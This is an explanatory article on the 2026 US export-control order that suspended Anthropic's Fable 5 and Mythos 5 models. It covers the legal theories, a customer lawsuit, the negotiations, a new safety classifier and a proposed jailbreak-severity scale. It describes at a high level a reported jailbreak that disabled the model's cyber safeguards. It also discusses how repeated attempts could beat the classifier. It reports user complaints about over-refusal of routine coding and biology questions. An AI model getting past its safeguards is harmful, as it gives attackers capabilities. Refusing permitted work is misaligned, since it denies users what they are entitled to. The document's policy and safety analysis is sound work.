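Anthropic still disagreed with the decision, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", a standard it thought the order did not meet.

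This position predated the order. Earlier in June, Rozenshtein recounts, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government have the power to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order had no published standard and no public outside assessment. But to the White House, Amodei's conduct on Friday looked inconsistent with his earlier warnings. The senior White House official told Politico that officials had heard him compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known flaw.

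Anthropic's broadest claim was that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. If the standard is that a model must have no jailbreaks, the claim is close to literally true. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times it was widely agreed that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks in these models.

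Officials had a narrower standard in mind. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so a company could still launch weaker models with imperfect safeguards. Even this standard would affect all frontier developers, because they are all trying to build models at that level. The government restricted the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

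### Effects on customers and staff

Anthropic's only figure for the number of people affected was hundreds of millions. That probably counts everyone who could have chosen Fable 5, since the model had been public for barely three days. Subscribers to Anthropic's premium plans were to have it free until 22 June and then pay for it with credits, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The shutdown lasted past that date.

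Most individual users only had to go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products had more to do, because any program that called the model by name now got an error, as Willison's did, unless its developers had set up a fallback.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also advised businesses to look for less visible connections, including test systems, automatic routing between models, and managed services or secondary platforms through which another provider might still be sending requests to a suspended model. Some companies could not switch models quickly because they had to validate a replacement or check their promises to clients before sending work to it. The firm also advised customers to find out which of their staff and contractors were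 foreign nationals. That is a new burden for a business that uses a model only as a coding assistant, and it would have remained if Anthropic had restored access only for Americans.

Legion LegalTech is the best-documented case. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As the plaintiff, Legion had reason to stress the harm, and it could still use Anthropic's other models. But its Canadian developers would have lost access even with a perfect nationality check, because the order covered them.

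The order also interrupted safety work. The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, was evaluating the models when it lost access. The European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and said it was assessing what the directive meant for its citizens.

The US government may have kept its access. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. These sources may have meant the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, or copies of the new models that the shutdown did not affect.

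Anthropic risked more than a few weeks of sales. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to go public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that investors might now doubt whether the company could stay at the front of the field if the government kept singling out its models.

Anthropic knew its employees' immigration status, so it could apply the order precisely to its own staff. An American engineer could keep using Fable 5, while a colleague on a work visa needed a licence. Axios reported that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers need the models for their jobs. The number of employees the order covered is not public, but it would be smaller than the number born abroad, since some of those are citizens or permanent residents.

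Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed fixing.

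## Whether using an AI model counts as an export

The order of 12 June depended on the idea that Anthropic exports something whenever a person abroad types a question to Fable 5 and gets an answer. BIS had for years told companies that letting people abroad use ordinary software on remote servers was not an export. The export rules are based on the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* pointed out, whereas Anthropic offered a service that people could use from anywhere at any time.

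That does not make the order unlawful. Export law has long covered software and technical data that exist only in electronic form, and Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework for its actions. But he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not have considered the problems raised by its text.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

The broader power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the export regulations. Section 4817(b)(1) directs the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", according to FindLaw's copy of the text. The secretary can therefore send an is-informed letter under this section, which doesn't list target countries.

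But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process described in the same section. The president leads this process, together with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would do much to slow its spread. The process must also include a public comment period.

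As far as published accounts show, Lutnick's letter does not cite any such finding about Fable 5 or frontier models in general. In their 18 June letter, which Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four Members of Congress asked him whether the department had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Jeffrey Kessler later testified that the is-informed letter needed no interagency review, but this does not fully answer their questions, because reviewing a letter is different from identifying a technology.

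The statute applies interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and presents them as an alternative to publishing further regulations. On that wording, the secretary may skip the rulemaking but must still identify the technology. The government might still argue that the secretary can impose an interim control before the slower identification process has finished, because the obvious meaning of "interim" is a stopgap.

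The other power, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires no such process. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires the risk that Lutnick invoked to involve a military-intelligence end use or end user from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or one of a few US-embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

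An end user here is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. An end use covers only developing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation, so using Fable 5 to break into a foreign ministry's email might not qualify. The government would do better to rely on the end user, because the GRU counts as one whatever it does with the model.

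BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, and applicants have to disclose everything they know about the military-intelligence use. Those terms make sense for a shipment that could end up with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. If BIS had applied them literally to Anthropic's customers, an application covering a hospital in Norway would have faced a presumption of denial even though there was no military-intelligence use to disclose.

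Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only on a technology that the government has identified. Section 744.22 applies without that identification, but it covers only a handful of countries. The government could argue that Lutnick was entitled to use the two sections together, but a court would more likely ask whether either one alone was enough to support the order he wrote.

### Whether a model is an item under the regulations

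The government's easiest argument is that the export regulations cover Fable 5. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover all items in the United States, with some exceptions. An item not on BIS's control list still falls into a residual category, EAR99, and BIS can require a licence for it under section 744.22. Fable 5 therefore did not need to be on the list.

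Whatever was exported had to be an item, which means a commodity, software or technology. The model's weights probably qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had also listed such weights under the code 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. The rule's provision on weights produced abroad still appeared in the official text of the regulations on 7 April 2026.

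But Lutnick wrote "model", not "weights". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's lawyers trace that wording back to at least 1996, so BIS is unlikely to have had anything like Claude in mind.

"Model" can mean either the weights or the running service. The weights are a controlled item, but customers never receive them. Customers do receive the service, but it is not a commodity, software or technology.

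Even something that qualifies as an item is exempt from the regulations once its owner has published it. Under section 734.7, unclassified software and technology count as published when they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, for instance through subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic could rely on this exemption. The argument looks weak because Anthropic sold answers and kept the weights secret, so subscribers could not pass Fable 5 on to anyone. It also offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations.

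Still, the exception is a problem for the government's theory. If every user of Fable 5 received the model, then Anthropic had been supplying it to the paying public by subscription, which begins to look like publication. To argue that this was not publication, the government would have to stress that subscribers could not copy the model or give it away, but that is also the best evidence that they never received it.

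### Whether an answer reveals the model

When the user is abroad, an export under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* requires an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States. Whether technology has been exported depends largely on whether someone has "released" it. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.

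A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. An essay in Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. The current definitions date from 2016, when BIS also revised its rules for cloud computing. According to the essay, BIS explained at the time that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

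BIS had also answered companies' questions about remote computing in three advisory opinions. In the first, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check in June 2026.

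In a January 2011 opinion, BIS did not regard foreign staff's maintenance of a cloud provider's servers as an export of customers' files to those staff, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The provider could still need a licence if the staff had access to other controlled technology.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the service most similar to an AI model. A company asked about an online shop whose customers run programs on a server instead of downloading them. BIS concluded that this does not export software, because the customer sends in data and gets processed data back. That description fits a prompt to Fable 5 almost exactly. Under the opinion, foreign government customers could use certain restricted encryption programs in this way without a licence. Companies have relied widely on all three opinions,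 according to Mayer Brown, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

The government could answer that each opinion applies only to the facts the company described, as BIS warned in 2009. The customers in that case ran programs with their own data on rented machines, and the provider could not see what they were running. Anthropic supplies the program, and the government worried about what the program can do. This distinction is less useful against the 2014 opinion, because the seller's server also held the program in that case.

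So the government would have to attack the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, and it could draw on some arguments from export lawyers. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as they would from their own hard drive. This is a serious objection from a security point of view, because a Russian officer who got working attack code from Fable 5 would have the code even if the model's weights stayed on an American server.

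But remote use differs somewhat from possession, because Anthropic can watch the traffic, tighten the safeguards and close the account. The definitions are also based on what leaves the country or what someone learns about the technology, not on how useful the service is.

Distillation gives the government a better argument because it lets the user copy some of the model's ability. If someone can train a rival model on Claude's answers, access to Claude might amount to a slow release of its technology. Harvard Law Review expected the Commerce Department to argue this. The department could have supported the argument by quoting Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers.

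In reply, the essay compares models to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people cannot easily read. BIS excludes object code from the rule on deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation arguably should not make letting someone use a model a release either.

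This argument is convincing for ordinary users, since someone who asks ten questions has distilled nothing. It is less convincing for a developer that has already collected millions of answers, because its access is no longer just potential. But that would justify requiring a licence only for suspected distillers, and even they end up with a new model that imitates Claude in some respects, without Claude's weights. Distillation also had little to do with the jailbreak that officials had given Anthropic as their reason.

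The government could also argue from the text that a customer's login for Fable 5 is "access information", a term that covers passwords, but it would still have to prove that using the login causes a release. BIS requires permission for any act that causes a release through access information, and a note to the neighbouring section on access information counts object code as software. The rule applies when using the password would release the technology or software itself, and a Fable 5 login only produces answers.

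### Whether the answers themselves are technology

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answer might itself count as technology under the EAR. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using the items they cover, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that explains how to build such a tool might qualify. The government would then not have to show that the user received the model, because the user receives the answer. BIS allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it noted that there "may be export of technology" even where no software is exported.

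The theory fits the government's actual worry better than any other theory does. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought BIS might have meant only to address what these models can produce for attackers, not to claim authority over AI models in general. But the theory fits the order less well because, as Harvard Law Review notes, Lutnick named the two models and mentioned neither their answers nor the controlled items they might help to build. Future answers also do not exist yet, so the ability to ask for them may again be only potential access.

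Most answers would not count as exports in any case. Legion LegalTech's customers use its software to draft legal documents, which has nothing to do with cyberattack tools. Even in security work, information about a flaw already listed in a public catalogue, as some of the flaws in Amazon's tests were, is probably published and therefore exempt. These reasons do not apply to newly written exploit code, so a licence requirement limited to such code would have been much easier to defend.

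Rozenshtein argued that to justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. A court would then have had to consider how serious the Amazon bypass was.

### Foreign persons inside the United States

The deemed export rule is fairly secure by comparison. Under it, any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress has apparently ratified BIS's authority to define exports this way.

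But the deemed-export rule applies only if there is a release, so it does not solve the government's earlier problem. An Indian accountant in Chicago who asks Fable 5 about tax learns no more about the model than one in Mumbai does. If anything, the government's case is weaker in Chicago. It could at least claim that something crossed a border on the way to Mumbai, but in Chicago it has only the deemed-export rule, which covers "source code (but not object code)". If the government described the running model as software to make its use look more like a conventional export, it would probably lose the deemed-export argument altogether, because the software a server executes is object code.

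### A prompt from Toronto and an engineer with the weights

Suppose a developer in Toronto pastes some code into Fable 5 and asks it to find the mistake. The request goes to a server in Virginia, which runs the model. Only the reply, a few paragraphs and a corrected version of the code, crosses the border into Canada.

Under BIS's 2014 reasoning, there is no export of software here. The reply may contain technology in the broad legal sense, but ordinary programming help does not normally need a licence for Canada. Lutnick's letter did not change this, because he required a licence for the model, not for programming help. The government therefore has to argue that the reply is a transmission or release of Fable 5 itself, and BIS's published definitions and opinions mostly support the opposite view.

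Suppose an engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco is an Indian citizen on a work visa and can inspect or copy Fable 5's weights. If the weights are technology, giving the engineer access to them is a deemed export to India, and a licence requirement for the model covers it on any reading. The 2011 BIS opinion would not exempt this access, because it exempted only content that belongs to a cloud provider's customers.

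The same engineer might also use the ordinary chat window to ask Fable 5 to shorten an email. The engineer then gets an answer, just as the developer in Toronto does, and there is no obvious release of the model. Lutnick required a licence for all these cases in the same terms, but the regulations clearly support that requirement only where someone handles the weights.

The result for Toronto could depend on where the server is. If Anthropic ran a copy of Fable 5 in a data centre in Montreal, the weights would have left the United States, and the government could have required a licence to send them there. The government could then have limited foreign use by controlling where Anthropic put its models, without treating each answer as an export.

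### From a few countries to the whole world

Neither Canada nor India is on the list in section 744.22. The government's best argument is that the export does not have to go to a listed country. BIS can act on a risk of diversion, which means that an item sent to one place ends up in another. The section also covers the listed countries' military-intelligence services "wherever located", which could include a GRU officer who opens an account from Toronto.

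Lutnick seems to have had something like this in mind when he exempted certain organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He still referred to exports and deemed exports, so he was not retreating from the claim that access is an export.

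The reply is that BIS may require a licence under this section only for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers". A letter about chips for suspected Chinese customers fits that wording, but a requirement that covers every foreign person is not specific in any ordinary sense. If a small chance of diversion were enough, BIS could use the section to stop exports of any useful product to any country, and the list of countries would serve little purpose.

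Section 4817 of ECRA avoids the problem of the list but has a weaker limit. When the secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider which countries face US export restrictions, who is likely to use the technology, and for what. Lutnick required the same licence for Canada as for Russia. The statute only requires him to consider the difference, so he may have done that and decided it did not matter, but his published reasons don't show that he did. To use section 4817, the government would also need to have identified the technology.

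### Other laws the government might have used

Sanctions law covers services more readily than export law does. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency and regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions under this act, and its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. In 2009 BIS reminded the cloud company that it might need Treasury's permission to serve some destinations. A sanctions order prohibiting the supply of Fable 5 would not have required proof of a release.

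According to Harvard Law Review, this route is nonetheless even weaker. The most relevant existing emergency, under Executive Order 13873, concerns foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The Trump administration designed that order for imports, and agencies acting under it have to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a ban that includes Canada, a US ally. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, which allowed Lutnick to act within hours.

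Congress has also barred the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. Section 4817 contains the same limit, since the secretary may not use that section to control technology described in the IEEPA provision, although the essay says the export regulations lack such a limit. Lutnick would have faced the objection under either law, at least as far as he relied on section 4817.

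The export regulations also cover some services. Section 744.6 restricts what Americans may do to help certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence organisations, whether or not they export anything. BIS told the cloud company in 2009 that the restrictions on missile, chemical and biological weapons work applied to it, even though its service was outside the rest of the regulations, but only if it knew that the service would directly assist such work. This rule suits a case in which Anthropic knew that it was serving the GRU, but it is a poor basis for cutting off everybody else because of what an unknown user might do.

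### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company with developers in Canada, made some of these arguments in a complaint it filed on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (case 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order while the case continued.

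Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit. When The Next Web asked it for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic had good reason to stay out because it was negotiating with the department that could restore its products. That left the legal challenge to a customer, which first had to connect its losses to an order addressed to another company.

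Legion's complaint, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, argued that Anthropic had made no independent decision and acted only under threat of enforcement. The order covered Legion's developers in Canada, so their loss of access followed directly from it. For Legion's American staff, the government could have replied that Anthropic chose to switch off more than Lutnick had demanded.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that all frontier models can review code for flaws.

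It also claimed that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. That is probably right, but it would not have won the case on its own, because Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the regulations, including items that have no classification of their own. A stronger argument is that access is not an item at all.

Lutnick did not rely on IEEPA, but Legion probably included a claim under it to use the act's limit on restricting informational materials. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argues in several paragraphs of its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials.

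Congress exempted export controls under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and its chapter on judicial review (section 4821, GovInfo), so a judge might well have dismissed the claim under that act without considering whether Lutnick had acted reasonably. The exemption does not remove the comment period that section 4817 requires, and courts sometimes hear claims that an official has acted entirely outside a statute. But they usually require a clear violation, which is harder to prove than a doubtful interpretation.

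The case ended without a ruling for or against the government's theory. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once it had access again. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, announced the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), dated 31 July. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

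### What Congress and BIS did about remote access

In January 2026, before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items it controls. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown's lawyers took the bill to mean that legislators thought BIS needed more authority, which Lutnick appeared to assume in his letter that it already had.

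This is good evidence of how people in Washington understood the law, and Rozenshtein read the House's vote the same way, but it is weaker evidence of what the law means. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an agency's existing power, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle what Congress intended in 2018. The bill would give BIS authority over access to controlled items, but a court would still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item and whether a concern about Russian military intelligence justifies requiring a licence for Toronto.

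Two members of the House made a similar assumption about chips. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported their argument that existing controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China but do not properly deal with Chinese customers who rent the same computing power. Under the bill, cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

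BIS went further in November with an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual prior comment period. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule would keep foreign customers from evading restrictions on advanced chips and servers by using them remotely through data centres in third countries. Unusually, it credited Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) described the target as China's remote access to advanced computing. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), likewise refers to semiconductors and certain activities of foreign data centres.

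The rule shows that BIS is now willing to regulate remote use through published regulations, which Mayer Brown's lawyers had warned cloud companies about in June. But the announcement does not mention access to AI models, and it concerns data-centre hardware abroad, which BIS already controls when it is shipped. A prompt sent from Toronto to a server in Virginia involves no such shipment, so the November rule does not provide the authority that Lutnick's order lacked.

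## How the controls on Anthropic were narrowed and lifted

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department rather than taking these legal arguments to court, and the department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

### The talks

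Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, Lutnick had several calls with Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs. The two led the negotiations for the company, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). For a meeting at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, Anthropic also flew in Logan Graham, who runs the team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Researchers from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director attended for the government, and Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in Evian, France.

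The meeting changed neither side's mind. Officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and reach Mythos's hacking abilities. The NSA had told them before the order that this was possible. Anthropic's team repeated that the concerns were overblown. A person close to the talks told AFP that the parties were not yet discussing lifting the restrictions (*No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration*, 2026).

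One of WIRED's sources said the department was willing to bring Fable 5 back, but probably only once Anthropic had fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. Taken literally, that condition was impossible to meet, since nobody knows how to rule out jailbreaks. The fix Anthropic eventually announced dealt with one reported technique.

The public learned little about the next eleven days. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described intense daily talks. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, a group of senators later complained to the department that it had negotiated "outside of public view". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Lutnick and Bessent both helped to calm the dispute. By 27 June several agencies had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed.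 The department had imposed the controls without an interagency review, but it apparently wanted other agencies' agreement before lifting them.

### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick addressed his second letter to Brown. He wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he dropped the licence requirement for three groups:

- the organisations listed in an annex to the letter;
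- the foreign employees of those organisations;
- Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor, which first reported the story. Lutnick exempted whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so a listed bank could give its employees access to Mythos 5 without checking their nationality. This approach would have been much harder to apply to Fable 5, which anyone with an account could use.

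Restoring Mythos 5 first made sense because it was protected mainly by the vetting of its users, and the government had now approved those users itself. This was so even though the complaint was about gaps in Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

The list left out Anthropic's partners abroad. The company had been extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. European officials and other US allies were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington, Semafor reported.

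The order of 12 June still applied to everyone not on the list, and to Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that the other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Axios reported that he could also change the list "at any time". He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks and with a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate on either.

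### The letter of 30 June and what it bound Anthropic to

Four days later Lutnick wrote to Brown again and withdrew the controls in the June 12 letter. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The word "now" implies that the risks had fallen since June 12, but he did not explain what had reduced them.

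According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the letter said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by two government contracts lawyers at the law firm Spencer Fane.

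The licence requirement was clearly meant to be legally binding, whether or not a court would have upheld it. Until 30 June, Anthropic risked prosecution if, without a licence, it gave Fable 5 to any foreign person or Mythos 5 to a foreign person outside the exempt groups. But as far as published accounts show, Lutnick attached no penalty to the three commitments, and the only consequence he named for breaking them was that the department might restore the licence requirement. He had reserved the right to do that anyway if circumstances changed, which could cover almost anything, so the commitments add little in law.

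Anthropic's commitments still matter in practice, because the department had just shown that it could take the company's best products off the market in an evening. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. They also noted that the terms of the commitments have not been disclosed, so Anthropic may have promised more than the public knows. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June order.

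Spencer Fane also thought the choice of Brown as the recipient was a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations. That may be true, but Brown had led the talks since the first weekend, which is enough to explain the choice.

In his post, Lutnick described two weeks of work to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government". In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) took this to mean that Fable 5 had to be aligned with American interests. A more natural reading is that the agencies had to agree with one another, which fits the report that the Pentagon and the NSA were still holding out on 27 June. The word "approve" is more surprising, because no law required the department's approval to launch a model.

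When asked on 2 September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied "We trust Anthropic" and said the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic published a longer list on 30 June:

1. **Early access.** For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, the government gets the model and its safeguards before a broad launch, so that it can test both. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
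2. **Quick sharing of safeguard failures.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and hand over the new safeguards for testing. It will also share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
3. **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up dedicated teams for shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for government testing and research.
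4. **A common industry standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The list is more specific than Lutnick's, but it contains no numbers. Anthropic did not specify how many days of early access it would give, how fast it would report a jailbreak, or how much computing power it would provide. The company acknowledged that the list combined new proposals with existing work, and it had been cooperating with the government on testing models before launch for nearly two years.

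Anthropic also did not promise to delay a launch if the testers object, or to withdraw a model when officials ask, which was what the two sides had argued about on 12 June. Under these commitments the government would probably learn of a problem like Amazon's earlier, perhaps before the launch, but it and Anthropic could still disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic answered that the rules should eventually become regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

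### The new classifier and its costs

The main technical change to Fable 5 was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

That figure covers one technique, and Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it or test results for variations. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring should notice 100 in a row, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, which is why the company doesn't rely on the classifier alone.

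Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, as they did at launch. That model reproduced the results in Amazon's report when Anthropic tested it, so someone who tries Amazon's technique today may get much the same help from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards intervene. The new classifier makes more sense as a way to keep people from Fable 5's stronger abilities than to deny them the specific answers Amazon's researchers got.

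The trade-off was more false alarms. Anthropic warned on X that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 for a while, and promised to refine the classifiers over the following weeks, Fox Business reported.

Within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with more restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. The new classifier probably did not cause the biology refusals, because it targets cybersecurity and Fable 5 already had separate safeguards for biology at launch. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and getting Opus 4.8 instead. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic has not published how much more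 often the model now blocks harmless requests.

Subscribers also complained about the terms. Anthropic at first let them use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. It later extended their access to 12 July, which gave them about as many days in total as it had promised before the shutdown.

### CAISI's tests

CAISI does not appear to have published anything about its tests of Fable 5. The only public account is one sentence from Anthropic, which said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extremely strong. Anthropic did not say what attacks the researchers tried, how long they spent, or whether they found other gaps.

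Resilient Cyber reported that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributed only the overall judgement to CAISI.

Lutnick's decision to lift the controls gives Anthropic's account some support. CAISI is part of his department, and going against its testers' advice would have been a considerable risk. He may have had other reasons, so his decision cannot replace published results.

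Anthropic's account is harder to reconcile with officials' statement that CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate. CAISI could have rejected an early repair and accepted a later one, but Anthropic reported that the researchers also thought highly of the original safeguards. Perhaps they thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. That would be reasonable, but it would make the worldwide shutdown harder to justify on technical grounds.

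### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft a few days later. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, and named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those helping to develop the scale. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software.

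Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
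- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

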